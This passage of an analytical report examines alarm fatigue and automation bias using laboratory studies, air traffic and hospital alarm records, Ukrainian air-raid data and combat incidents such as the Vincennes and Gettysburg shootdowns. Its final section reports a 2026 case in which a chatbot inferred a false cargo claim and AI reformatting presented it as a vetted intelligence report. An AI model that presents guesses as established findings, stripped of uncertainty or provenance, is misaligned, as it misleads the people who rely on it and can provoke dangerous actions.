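| Two grades | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | about 11 | about 12 |
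| Three grades | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | about 9 | about 9 |

Grading the alerts greatly reduced unnecessary repairs. The drop in missed faults was not statistically significant, and Wiczorek and colleagues stress that misses are the more dangerous error. With three grades, people treated yellow warnings almost as if they were green, ignoring 33 of 34, although about six of the 34 were real.

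Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, then tested whether people need the grades at all by comparing graded alarms with a plain alarm set to a stricter threshold, so that 69% of its alerts were real. The strict alarm flagged fewer of the bad containers, yet its users missed the fewest. The table's figures show how this can happen. An alarm that covered only the red and amber containers would go off 34 times and fail to flag about seven of the 30 bad ones. If people answered all 34 alarms, they would miss only those seven, fewer than with any system in the table.

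Applying this result directly to bomb detectors would be risky. Threats on a patrol are usually much rarer than bad containers were in the experiment, so even a strict alarm would often be wrong. The experiment also deducted the same number of points for a missed fault as for an unnecessary repair, whereas a missed bomb does far more harm than an unnecessary move.

The grade also has to reflect how likely the alert is to be true. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from extra alert levels in their cockpit experiment, but Wiczorek and Manzey object that those levels reflected the distance between aircraft instead. Similarly, a trace detector that graded its alarms by peak height might show a soldier's fingerprint with traces of C-4 in red and a real bomb in yellow, because grime can weaken the bomb's signal.

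### Four ways to treat an alert that probably doesn't matter

When the software on the patrol leader's tablet rates an alert as probably irrelevant, it can suppress the alert, hold it until the fight ends, list it at low priority, or show it at once with its probability and the reason for it. The experiments above don't compare these four options directly, so the comparison below combines their findings with the harms in the patrol example.

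| Treatment | Trace alarm on the pickup | Warm shape behind the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress | No distraction, but nobody knows about the residue when the patrol moves | Nobody watches the gate unless a soldier thinks of it |
| Hold until the fight ends | Arrives when somebody may want to walk past the pickup | Arrives too late if the person is a gunman |
| List at low priority | Stays available, but the leader probably won't read it under fire | The leader probably won't read it before the person moves |
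| Show with probability and reason | Lets the leader weigh the bomb against the rifleman, but takes attention | Prompts a look at the gate, or a shot if the leader trusts the number too much |

Suppressing the trace alarm could hide useful information even while the patrol has solid cover. The software may not know that two soldiers are crouching against the pickup, or that the leader has just noticed its sagging axle, and either fact could make the alarm worth acting on. Suppression also makes a blank screen less reliable, because soldiers can't tell whether the detector found nothing or the software discarded what it found.

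Hospitals have struggled with this choice. *Alert Fatigue*, from the US health-care research agency AHRQ, cites a 2016 commentary which found that developers were reluctant to remove drug warnings because they feared liability if a patient was harmed. Proposed guidelines would keep high-severity alerts and silence or remove the rest. A military supplier might share this fear and leave soldiers to deal with every alert. Merging duplicates, such as the patrol's own trace alarm and a headquarters report based on it, is much safer than removing alerts because it loses no evidence.

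A system could hold alerts that are probably irrelevant until the fight ends, much as airliners already hold back many cockpit warnings during take-off. Above roughly 80 knots, the airliner's system delays alerts about minor faults until the aircraft has climbed away, because such an alert could distract the crew or lead them to brake when the greater danger is running off the end of the runway. The crew generally still gets warnings that may require immediate action, such as those for engine failure.

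Delaying alerts during take-off works because engineers have decided in advance which faults can wait, and because the aircraft's speed and height show when take-off begins and ends. The delay also lasts only a minute or two. A firefight can last for hours, and no sensor can detect whether a lull is the end of it. The leader could release the held alerts by hand, but might forget. A soldier's position would be a better trigger for the pickup alarm. The tablet could hold the alarm while everyone stays behind the wall and sound it as soon as somebody moves towards the vehicle.

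Another approach adapts alerts to the soldier's workload. In *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012) tested a wearable system outdoors that estimates workload from brain and heart sensors, then manages messages according to their priority and how busy the soldier is. In an earlier experiment by the Honeywell team, such a system improved people's understanding of messages and awareness of their situation when workload was high. But it depends on correct priorities. If the software wrongly ranks the warm shape as unimportant, it will hold back the alert while the leader is busy with the rifleman, when a second gunman would be hardest to notice.

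Held alerts can also arrive all at once. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton and colleagues describe a study of a skilled plant operator who never seemed to use more than four alarms when seven came up together, and often used only one. If thirty alerts appear on the tablet when the shooting stops, the pickup should be near the top, and the alert for the warm shape should show when it was seen. Otherwise the leader may send soldiers to search for someone who left ten minutes ago.

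Listing an alert silently at low priority keeps the evidence and doesn't interrupt. For a leader under fire, this may be little better than suppressing the alert, since participants with three grades of alert ignored nearly all the yellow warnings even though they were not under fire. The list makes more sense if somebody else reads it. A drone operator at the base could see the entry for the pickup, look into the truck bed and call the leader only if there is something there.

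A display can also dim low-priority items. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St John, Manes and colleagues, 2004), 27 experienced US Navy personnel defended against simulated air attacks using software that dimmed the symbols of aircraft it rated less threatening. The dimmed symbols stayed on the screen, so users could still look at one that the software had underrated. The tablet could similarly show a faint mark for the pickup, which a soldier planning a route past it would see without opening a list.

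An alert that shows both a probability and a reason, such as "explosive residue on door handle, bomb about 15% likely, no other sign", gives the leader the most information. The reason is often more useful than the number because the leader can compare it with facts the software lacks, such as who handled ammunition that morning. But the alert takes time to read, and the 15% depends on a rough estimate of how common bombs are.

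The two alerts should therefore be shown differently. The pickup alarm can stay a faint mark on the map until somebody moves towards the vehicle. The warm shape needs an immediate alert, but only to get one soldier to watch the gate. A short message such as "movement behind left wall" would do that without suggesting a target. A drone detector's warning should never be delayed or put in a list, because it is useless after a few seconds.

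### Wording confidence in a threat report

The words "confidence high" in the patrol's report could refer to several things. There may be a 99% chance that the detector found RDX on the cloth, but a 15% chance of a bomb in the pickup and an even lower chance of a planned ambush. If software attaches one confidence label to the whole message, a reader will naturally apply it to the most alarming part. US intelligence standards address a similar confusion by telling analysts not to combine an event's likelihood and their confidence in that judgement in the same sentence.

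An alert's wording can also be a poor guide to how likely it is to be true. Wiczorek and colleagues compared alarm systems that all displayed short messages with coloured lights. "Too high" was true 43% of the time in the system with one kind of alarm and 88% of the time in the graded ones. "Potentially too high" was true 29% of the time with two grades of alert and 18% with three, and "probably too high" was true only half the time. Participants coped because they had practised with feedback and then learned the true rates. A soldier who moves from one unit's software to another's could see the same word and assume the same odds.

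Numbers avoid that problem but can make an estimate seem more certain than it is. Gardony and colleagues cite research in which frequencies, such as "1 out of 10", communicated uncertainty better than percentages, particularly to people less comfortable with numbers. Their own display used a row of ten dots to apply this principle, but it gave soldiers no overall advantage. A format that helps people understand a hospital leaflet may not help a soldier who has three seconds to decide whether to shoot.

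These experiments used icons, lights, bars and fixed phrases. None gave soldiers an AI-written paragraph and varied only the confidence wording, so they provide no direct evidence on whether "possible", "high confidence" or "15%" leads to better decisions in such a report. They do support separating what the sensor detected from what the software inferred. For the patrol, that would mean two separate entries, "RDX residue on pickup door handle, source unknown" and "warm shape behind courtyard wall, no weapon seen", without the word "ambush" in either.

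## Records of alarm systems in daily and wartime use

Participants in laboratory experiments usually work with an alarm for an hour or two. Records from working systems show how people treat alarms after months or years, when mistakes can kill and threats occur at their real frequency. In the records below, frequent false alerts did not seem to make air traffic controllers miss real ones, but hospital nurses took longer to reach patients whose monitors had alarmed often, and Ukrainians moved less after air-raid alerts as the war went on.

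### What logs cannot show

In records of daily use, the effect of false alarms can be hard to separate from the effect of workload. A hospital ward with more alarms may also have sicker patients and busier nurses, so slow responses there could come from the workload. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving two groups the same work and changing only the alarm.

Logs also seldom record why someone did not respond. If a patrol's tablet logged the trace alarm on the pickup and then nothing for ten minutes, the log would look the same whether the leader never noticed the alarm, did not believe it or already had everyone behind solid cover.

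Even a count of unanswered alerts can be misleading. Suppose 28% of alerts are false at one site and 58% at another, and operators at both ignore every false alert and answer every real one. The second site would leave about twice the share of alerts unanswered, although nobody there made a mistake. To find a cry-wolf effect, researchers have to look at the real alerts separately.

### Air traffic controllers who act before the alert

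A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues used recorded flight paths to study 495 of these alerts at US centres that handle aircraft between airports. They classed 45% as false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real or that controllers responded later. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports that aircraft did not come too close more often at these centres.

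The comparison of five centres did not show the cry-wolf effect found in the laboratory, although with so few centres it could have missed a small effect. Controllers had often dealt with the problem before the alert, because they could see both aircraft on the radar screen.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, matched 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said. Controllers responded to 394 aircraft, and for 67% of these they responded before the alert. At the centres that handle traffic between airports, controllers gave no response to 62% of alerts, many of which needed none. Almost a third of alerts there ended within 12 seconds, too soon for any instruction to have taken effect, and about half of the aircraft had a special status, such as military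 aircraft flying close together by arrangement.

When controllers did respond after an alert, they typically waited more than a minute. Allendoerfer and colleagues think the controllers were watching how the situation developed, although the delay would look like neglect in a log of reaction times alone.

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. The estimate counts every unanswered alert as a nuisance if no official error followed. By the same standard, an alert about a real bomb would be a nuisance if a leader ignored it and the bomb failed to go off. They acknowledge that they cannot know what a controller knew at the time. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in their wider sample led to an official error, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of about one in 500.

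Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the alert software, while Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted fewer nuisance alerts, mainly because research in other fields suggested that such alerts desensitise people. The flight records give little support to that concern, but an alert that a controller correctly ignores still interrupts other work, which is a good enough reason to remove it. Among other changes, Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed a snooze function that would bring back a silenced alert if it lasted too long or became more urgent.

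About half of the alerts in the American records were real, so these results may not apply to systems whose alerts are almost all false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers a West African system in which experts classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false. The false alerts occurred partly because the system misaligned position data from different sensors. The paper also suggests that distrust may spread to other warnings with the same sound. This could happen to a soldier whose tablet makes the same beep for explosive traces and drones.

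### Nurses and bedside monitors

Most hospital alarms need no action, and many of these are nuisance alarms rather than false ones. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about a patient's condition were correct, but only 13% needed action. On an ordinary ward, 39% were correct and 1% needed action. Eliminating every false alarm would therefore have removed only about a quarter of these alarms in intensive care.

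The researchers then looked at alarms that could signal a life-threatening problem and that sounded when no doctor or nurse was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in, and counted how many of the same patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action.

| Recent alarms that needed no action | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
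|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

The typical response became much slower in intensive care. On the ward it hardly changed, but the slowest responses became far slower. This pattern may not show in an average, but it matters because an alarm left unanswered for an hour may be real.

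Bonafide and colleagues write that alarm fatigue could explain these results, but they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload. The busiest intensive-care group contains only 27 alarms. A nurse who has just examined a patient may also have good reason to wait when the same monitor sounds again. Most alarms sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse elsewhere could not tell from it whether the patient had a dangerous drop in oxygen or a slightly fast pulse.

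A later study at the same hospital suggests that nurses can still pick out the critical alarms. HealthDay reported that researchers filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients and recorded 11,745 alarms, of which they considered 50 critical. Nurses answered those 50 in about a minute on average, while half of all alarms went unanswered for 10.4 minutes or more. Nurses with one patient responded faster than those with several, so workload probably explains part of the delay.

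But sorting alarms by habit can fail. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an interview study, one nurse described silencing an alarm without checking it if the same alarm had sounded for days. Another nurse recalled a colleague who had her back to a patient when his blood pressure dropped. Somebody had silenced the alarm, and staff noticed the drop too late to prevent a poor recovery.

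### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

Hospitals can reduce unnecessary alarms fairly easily. The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites a US project that adjusted the alarm limits for heart and breathing rates by 15% and had 43% fewer alarms that needed no action. It reported no loss of patient safety, but missed emergencies are so rare that an increase could easily go unnoticed in a small project.

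Training nurses to manage alarms also seems to help. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the number of recorded alarms fell from 694 to 522 after training, and the share that were false fell from 79.5% to 48.9%. But those percentages imply that true alarms rose from about 141 to 262. Training is unlikely to have caused all of that increase, so the patients may have been sicker in the second period.

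There is less evidence that people respond better when there are fewer alarms. In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025) studied two Israeli intensive care units that gave nurses the authority to set the monitors' alarm limits. Previously, only doctors officially had that authority, but some nurses already set limits in practice. Observers counted any visible reaction as a response, even a glance at the screen.

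In the children's unit, staff responded to 65% of monitor alarms before the change and 69% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the adult unit, the number of alarms per half-hour session fell from about 23 to 11, but the response rate for monitor alarms also fell, from 64% to 45%. The abstract gives an unchanged response rate of 50%, which does not match the detailed results. Most of the drop in alarms seems to have come from ventilators, which the new authority did not cover.

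Ron and colleagues interpret the results as a shift towards more selective responses. That is possible, but their data don't show whether staff ignored the right alarms. The two rounds of observation were also about 18 months apart, and the war that began in October 2023 fell between them. The study therefore does not show that giving nurses control made them less responsive, but it does give reason not to assume that staff in a quieter unit are more attentive.

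A reminder tool had more promising results in *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*. Nurses who used it adjusted alarm limits more often than a control group. They also responded faster than they had before using it, but that comparison did not include the control group.

Freeing the patrol's attention is reason enough to reduce alerts. The leader may not trust the remaining alerts more until noticing that they have become more accurate, which could take weeks.

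### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine and Israel

The largest wartime record covers civilians taking shelter, not soldiers or operators of weapons or sensors. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) combined 3,256 air-raid alerts from March to September 2022 with location data from about 17 million mobile devices. It compared how far the devices moved minute by minute, from ten minutes before an alert to thirty minutes after it. Movement was steady before the alerts and rose sharply afterwards, so the alerts very probably caused the change.

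People responded much less to alerts from July to September than in the first months. The researchers checked several explanations other than people ignoring the alerts. If people had switched to nearby basements, their phones should still have moved downwards, but this movement declined too. If more people had stayed at home between two solid walls, which the government recommended as an alternative to a shelter, the decline should have been smaller among people who were already outdoors, but it was almost the same.

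Van Dijcke and colleagues also tested for a cry-wolf effect by comparing places with many recent false alerts to places with few. The response fell by similar amounts in both. It fell more where people had spent longer under alerts in the previous three weeks, and the team concludes that alert fatigue was the main cause of the decline.

That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the evidence. An alert covers a whole region or district, so it can count as true when a missile hits a town 50 kilometres away. After several months, people may shelter less because they have learned that even a true alert seldom means danger on their own street. Comparing local false-alert rates wouldn't reveal this, because the alerts could be equally accurate in both groups and still be mostly irrelevant to each person.

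Declining response probably had serious consequences. The researchers estimate that 8–15% of the actual civilian casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding to alerts as they did at first. They also estimate that moving after alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties. They give this as 35–45% of the number that occurred, which is about 26–31% of the number that would have occurred without that movement. These figures assume that the link between movement and casualties in the early months was causal and stayed the same.

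Two findings suggest that the decline is partly reversible. People responded about 50% more strongly when the government had also issued a nationwide warning based on specific intelligence. People at the front line responded about twice as strongly as those 275 kilometres farther away within the same alert region. But the response near the front also fell in the last period, so being close to danger did not fully prevent the decline.

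*The cost of ongoing war* reports that alerts in Israel fell from 7,918 in October 2023 to about 629 a month in spring 2024. The study surveyed people about traumatic stress and did not measure sheltering, so it can't show whether Israelis became less responsive to alerts.

### Seeing the threat, the burden of responding and learning the outcome

Controllers, nurses and civilians differ in whether they can see the threat themselves, what they give up by responding, and whether they later learn if the alert was true. The table adds three alerts a soldier might get in a firefight.

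| Person and alert | Can they see the threat? | What does responding take? | Do they learn if the alert was true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, conflict alert | Usually, on the radar screen | A few seconds of speech, or a change of course | Yes, within minutes |
| Nurse outside the room, monitor alarm | Only by going to look | A walk, and time away from other patients | Usually, if they go |
| Civilian in Ukraine, air-raid alert | Rarely before impact | Often an hour in shelter | Sometimes, from explosions or news |
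| Soldier, warm shape behind the wall | Only if the person moves into view | A glance at the gate | Sometimes, within minutes |
| Soldier, trace alarm on the pickup | No | A run across a street under fire | Rarely |
| Soldier, drone detector | Perhaps in the last seconds | A dive for cover | Often, but not if the drone flies past unseen |

Being able to see the threat seems to have protected controllers from the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was harder to picture from the aircraft's paths, controllers depended more on the system for warnings but responded to them less. For a soldier, this dangerous combination would mean assuming that an unmarked vehicle is safe and dismissing the alarm on a marked one.

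This seems to contradict the experiments with military personnel, in which people followed a machine more when they could not check its answer. Experience may explain the difference, since Holbrook's participants had never seen the robot fail, while the controllers had worked for years with a system that was wrong almost half the time. If so, soldiers may trust a new detector too much in their first weeks and too little after several months of false alarms.

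The disruption a response causes also affects which response people choose. When controllers acted, they warned 91% of the aircraft about nearby traffic but told only about a third to change course, since a new course can create new conflicts. Israeli law requires new homes to have a protected room, as *Civilians under missile attack* explains, so many people can take shelter without leaving home. A patrol can similarly choose positions with solid cover within a few steps, so that a drone alert interrupts the soldiers for only seconds and they have less reason to start ignoring it.

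The soldier's greatest disadvantage is usually the lack of feedback on whether an alarm was right. In the later study at the children's hospital, nurses took 5.5 minutes to respond to patients who had already had an alarm that needed treatment, compared with 10.7 minutes for others. Those patients may have been sicker, but one confirmed alarm is also good evidence that the next deserves attention. If the patrol leaves the village without examining the pickup, the leader will never know whether the alarm was right, and may remember it as false only because nothing exploded.

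Three settings are too few to show how much each difference matters, especially since controllers and nurses also have training and can be investigated if they ignore a real alert. Still, the trace alarm compares badly on each of these differences, and only the lack of feedback is easy to change. Engineers who search the pickup after the fight can tell the patrol what they found, and the leader can note in the log why nobody moved.

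## Combat incidents in which alerts were ignored, misread or believed

After a missile hits a ship or a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, investigators question the people involved and examine the recorded data. They can often establish who saw which alert and how that person interpreted it, which an alarm log can't show. In the incidents below, people silenced alarms, misread correct data or believed incorrect output. In most of them, someone nearby already had the information that would have corrected the mistake.

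### USS Stark and a silenced alarm

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The ship had a system that tracked radar signals and warned of threatening ones. According to a 1987 New York Times report quoted by Cazares, somebody had switched off the audible alarm because its frequent beeps bothered him. The system still flashed a warning on the screen, but the operator was looking away.

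Switching off the sound, unlike ignoring a single beep, dismissed every later beep, whatever its cause. From then on, the warning worked only if someone happened to be watching the screen. Whoever switched it off may have been right that every earlier beep was irrelevant, since the Gulf was full of radars and few belonged to attackers.

The alarm was only part of the failure. The crew already knew about the jet from an American radar plane and had radioed its pilot. For years, Iraqi pilots had attacked ships that traded with Iran without attacking an American warship, so the crew had fair reason to think a distant Iraqi jet was harmless. That reason was much weaker once the jet turned towards the Stark. The missiles took about two minutes to arrive, and the crew never fired a weapon or launched a decoy. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found that the rules of engagement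 had allowed the crew to defend the ship, and held the captain and the officers on watch responsible for not doing so. The sound of the alarm might have prompted them to act a little earlier, but nobody can know whether that would have been enough.

People also silence alarms that are not false. Cazares describes an American train collision in the same year. Investigators found that someone had wrapped tape around the warning whistle in the locomotive's cab. Train crews sometimes muffled the whistle because the sound was annoying. A designer can fix a harsh sound far more easily than a high false-alarm rate, so it makes sense to find out which is bothering the crew.

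### Chemical alarms in the 1991 Gulf War

Four years after the attack on the Stark, American troops took thousands of automatic chemical alarms to the Gulf War. The most common model, the M8A1, drew in air and sounded when it seemed to detect nerve agent. The alarms sounded repeatedly. Harmless vapours could set them off, as with the trace detectors described earlier, and military camps had plenty of exhaust and smoke.

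When an alarm sounded, troops were supposed to put on masks and protective clothing at once, then test the air with a hand-held kit, which took 15 minutes or more. This order made sense because nerve agent can kill within minutes, a mask goes on in seconds, and troops needed the slower test only to decide when to take it off. But a full protective suit is hot and makes most work harder, so every alarm added to the burden. Some veterans later said their units switched the alarms off because they sounded so often.

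The Defense Department and a presidential advisory committee investigated the alarms after the war, when many veterans had fallen ill. Neither found convincing evidence of an Iraqi chemical attack, and the department attributed most of the alarms to other causes. However, in 1996 it acknowledged that American engineers had blown up rockets filled with nerve agent at the Khamisiyah depot in March 1991 without knowing what was in them. Troops downwind may have inhaled small amounts.

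Nobody can now tell which of the alarms were false. A kit used 15 minutes after an alarm tested different air, so a negative result did not prove the alarm false. Silence did not rule out small amounts of chemical agent either, because the M8A1 was designed to warn of doses that would soon disable a soldier. Many people stopped responding to an alarm that kept sounding, but nobody can determine how often they were right to do so.

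### USS Vincennes and correct data that the crew misread

The Stark's crew did too little about an aircraft they thought was harmless. On 3 July 1988, little more than a year later, the cruiser USS Vincennes was in the same waters when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's AEGIS system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them, had worked correctly. Kahn and colleagues write that it showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, while the crew reported a descending military aircraft. Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's statements with the system's recordings. The airliner had sent a civilian identification code throughout. An operator also reported a military code, which probably came from an aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner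 had just left. The captain decided to fire within about four minutes of learning of the aircraft.

The investigators suggested that stress and expectation led crew members to interpret what they saw as the attack they were expecting. The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian boats, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and the crew knew about the attack on the Stark. The Canadian reservists who had read a general threat warning made a milder version of the same error.

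The system's altitude display made the error easier to make. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its altitude on a small display, remember the figure and compare it with a later one. This is much harder during a gun battle, when several people are talking at once, than at a quiet desk. An upward arrow would have shown the climb in a form that is hard to misremember.

The evidence from the Vincennes incident fits a misreading better than a bias against automation, which is how Kahn and colleagues discuss it. They base their view on Navy training that favoured human judgement over the system's. But people can reject a machine's advice only if they have understood it, and several of the crew seem to have believed that the system itself was showing a descending military aircraft. More trust in AEGIS would not have helped the captain, because his crew misreported what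 it showed.

A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, contains a rule that could produce a similar disaster. The rule concerns identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries aircraft much as the rifle-mounted aids queried soldiers. The manual warns that this equipment may be faulty and advises getting other aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. If time is short, however, the crew must assume that a contact is an enemy unless it replies correctly. An airliner cannot give a military reply, and a ship with broken equipment may not receive one from a friendly jet. The rule is therefore reasonable only where nearly all aircraft that fail to reply are hostile.

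### Patriot batteries that fired on allied aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, whose two crew died. The second was an American F/A-18, whose pilot died. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy battery and fired at it.

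*Anatomy of a Fratricide*, by the Indian Air Force officer Shukla, summarises the American and British inquiries into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery fired in self-defence. The Tornado's IFF was probably not working. The British board criticised the system's criteria for recognising such missiles, as well as the battery crew's training and rules of engagement. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the aircraft around them.

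The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the British account, a pause could have given the system time to correct its classification or others time to identify the track. Pausing would have been dangerous if anti-radiation missiles had been common, because a real one could have destroyed the radar in the meantime. A pause was worth that risk only if the alert was very likely to be false, which it was, because nobody expected such missiles in that region.

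In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Kahn and colleagues report that the board blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays, software and procedures that did not suit the mission. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, mainly because ballistic missiles leave little time to react. Training consisted largely of rote drills. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 war also encouraged crews to trust it.

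The board also compared about 41,000 coalition flights with only nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missile alerts alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile alerts would have been false. A crew trained to fire at every missile alert would have had no reason to expect so many to be false.

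In some of the incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. These are the clearest cases of automation bias among the incidents, because the machine gave a wrong classification and people approved it without enough questioning. They are also the cases in which the organisation did most to produce the bias, since the Army had taught operators to fire within seconds.

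### USS Gettysburg and the missing friendly signal

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected just before a missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. A year later, the Navy published its investigation with many passages blacked out.

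The ship's systems showed the jets as "unknown", never as missiles, but the crew took them for cruise missiles like those Yemen's Houthi forces had fired at the ships a few hours earlier. A working IFF system would have identified the jets as friendly, but the Gettysburg's kept failing. According to Shukla, it failed an average of 11 times a day in the week before the incident and five more times in the last five hours, and the crew did not report these failures to their superiors. The operators had just started their shift and did not know about the fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). The data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions had also been down for about three hours that evening.

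An "unknown" label is evidence of a missile only if the IFF is working. Suppose that, before any query, a contact on that path is ten times as likely to be a returning jet as a missile. Missiles never reply, so if the equipment works and only 2% of friendly jets fail to reply, "unknown" raises the chance of a missile from 9% to 83%. If the equipment is down, no jet can reply either, and the chance stays at 9%. The operators could not correct for this because nobody had told them they needed to.

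They also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, so a missile seemed likely whatever the label. But the first jet had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, so somebody in the strike group knew it was coming in. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage at the time while a helicopter landed, and that the radar plane overhead had problems with its own radar.

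The decision to fire took a minute or two. In Shukla's timeline, the ship detected the two contacts at 23:23 GMT, announced the first shot at 23:24 and fired the second missile about 40 seconds later. Someone then called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the officer in charge of the strike group's watch did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

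Investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and concluded that he had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and the cruiser crew's failure to challenge the mistake forcefully. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

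The Gettysburg case is mainly one in which people believed a machine. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, and Seck quotes their finding of "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and data link were working. Unlike the Patriot crews, who accepted a wrong classification, the Gettysburg's crew assumed that the system would have recognised a friend. Participants in Bryant and Smith's experiment made the same assumption when they shot friends who had not yet appeared on a delayed map.

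The operators on the new shift are harder to call biased. Trusting equipment that nobody has reported as faulty is normal, and an operator who doubted every display could not do the job. The people who knew of the failures and did not report them had a better chance to prevent the mistake. The finding against the captain is stronger because other data contradicted the label, although redactions make it hard to judge how much of that data reached him.

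The IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in AEGIS, according to TWZ. It has also started 15 training initiatives. Repairs will reduce failures, but crews also need to know when one happens. The Gettysburg's new shift would have learned from a label such as "unknown, IFF down" that IFF had failed, which was missing from their handover. The Canadian experiments with rifle-mounted aids support this kind of combined label.

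### A chatbot's guess in the format of an intelligence report

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to a summary by Ynetnews, armed personnel were getting ready to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

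The account comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. No official inquiry is public. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

The error passed through several steps. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and drew a conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard intelligence report format, and sent out the report.

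At the first step, the analyst could see that the conclusion came from a chatbot, which was a reason to doubt it and to ask which line of the manifest or which intercepted message supported it. The second step, in which the AI rewrote the answer in the standard report format, removed that reminder. Commanders know this format from reports in which an analyst has compared the sources and decided how far to trust them, so they would probably assume that someone had done the same here, although apparently nobody had. If the chatbot's first answer contained a "possibly", the rewriting could also have removed it, but the published accounts do not quote either text.

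The conclusion may have looked stronger because the report drew on two kinds of evidence, public records and secret signals. But if neither source mentioned nuclear components and the chatbot inferred them by combining the two, the claim had no independent support. The patrol's threat report about an ambush had the same weakness.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That probably describes the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it against the manifest. It describes the commanders less well. The report was "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and nothing in the published accounts suggests they knew a chatbot was behind it. They trusted what looked like an analyst's work. Teaching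 them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped, because they had no sign that AI was involved. A label like the one the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency puts on its machine-generated products would have given them that sign.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology increases the pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to such tools may check them less.

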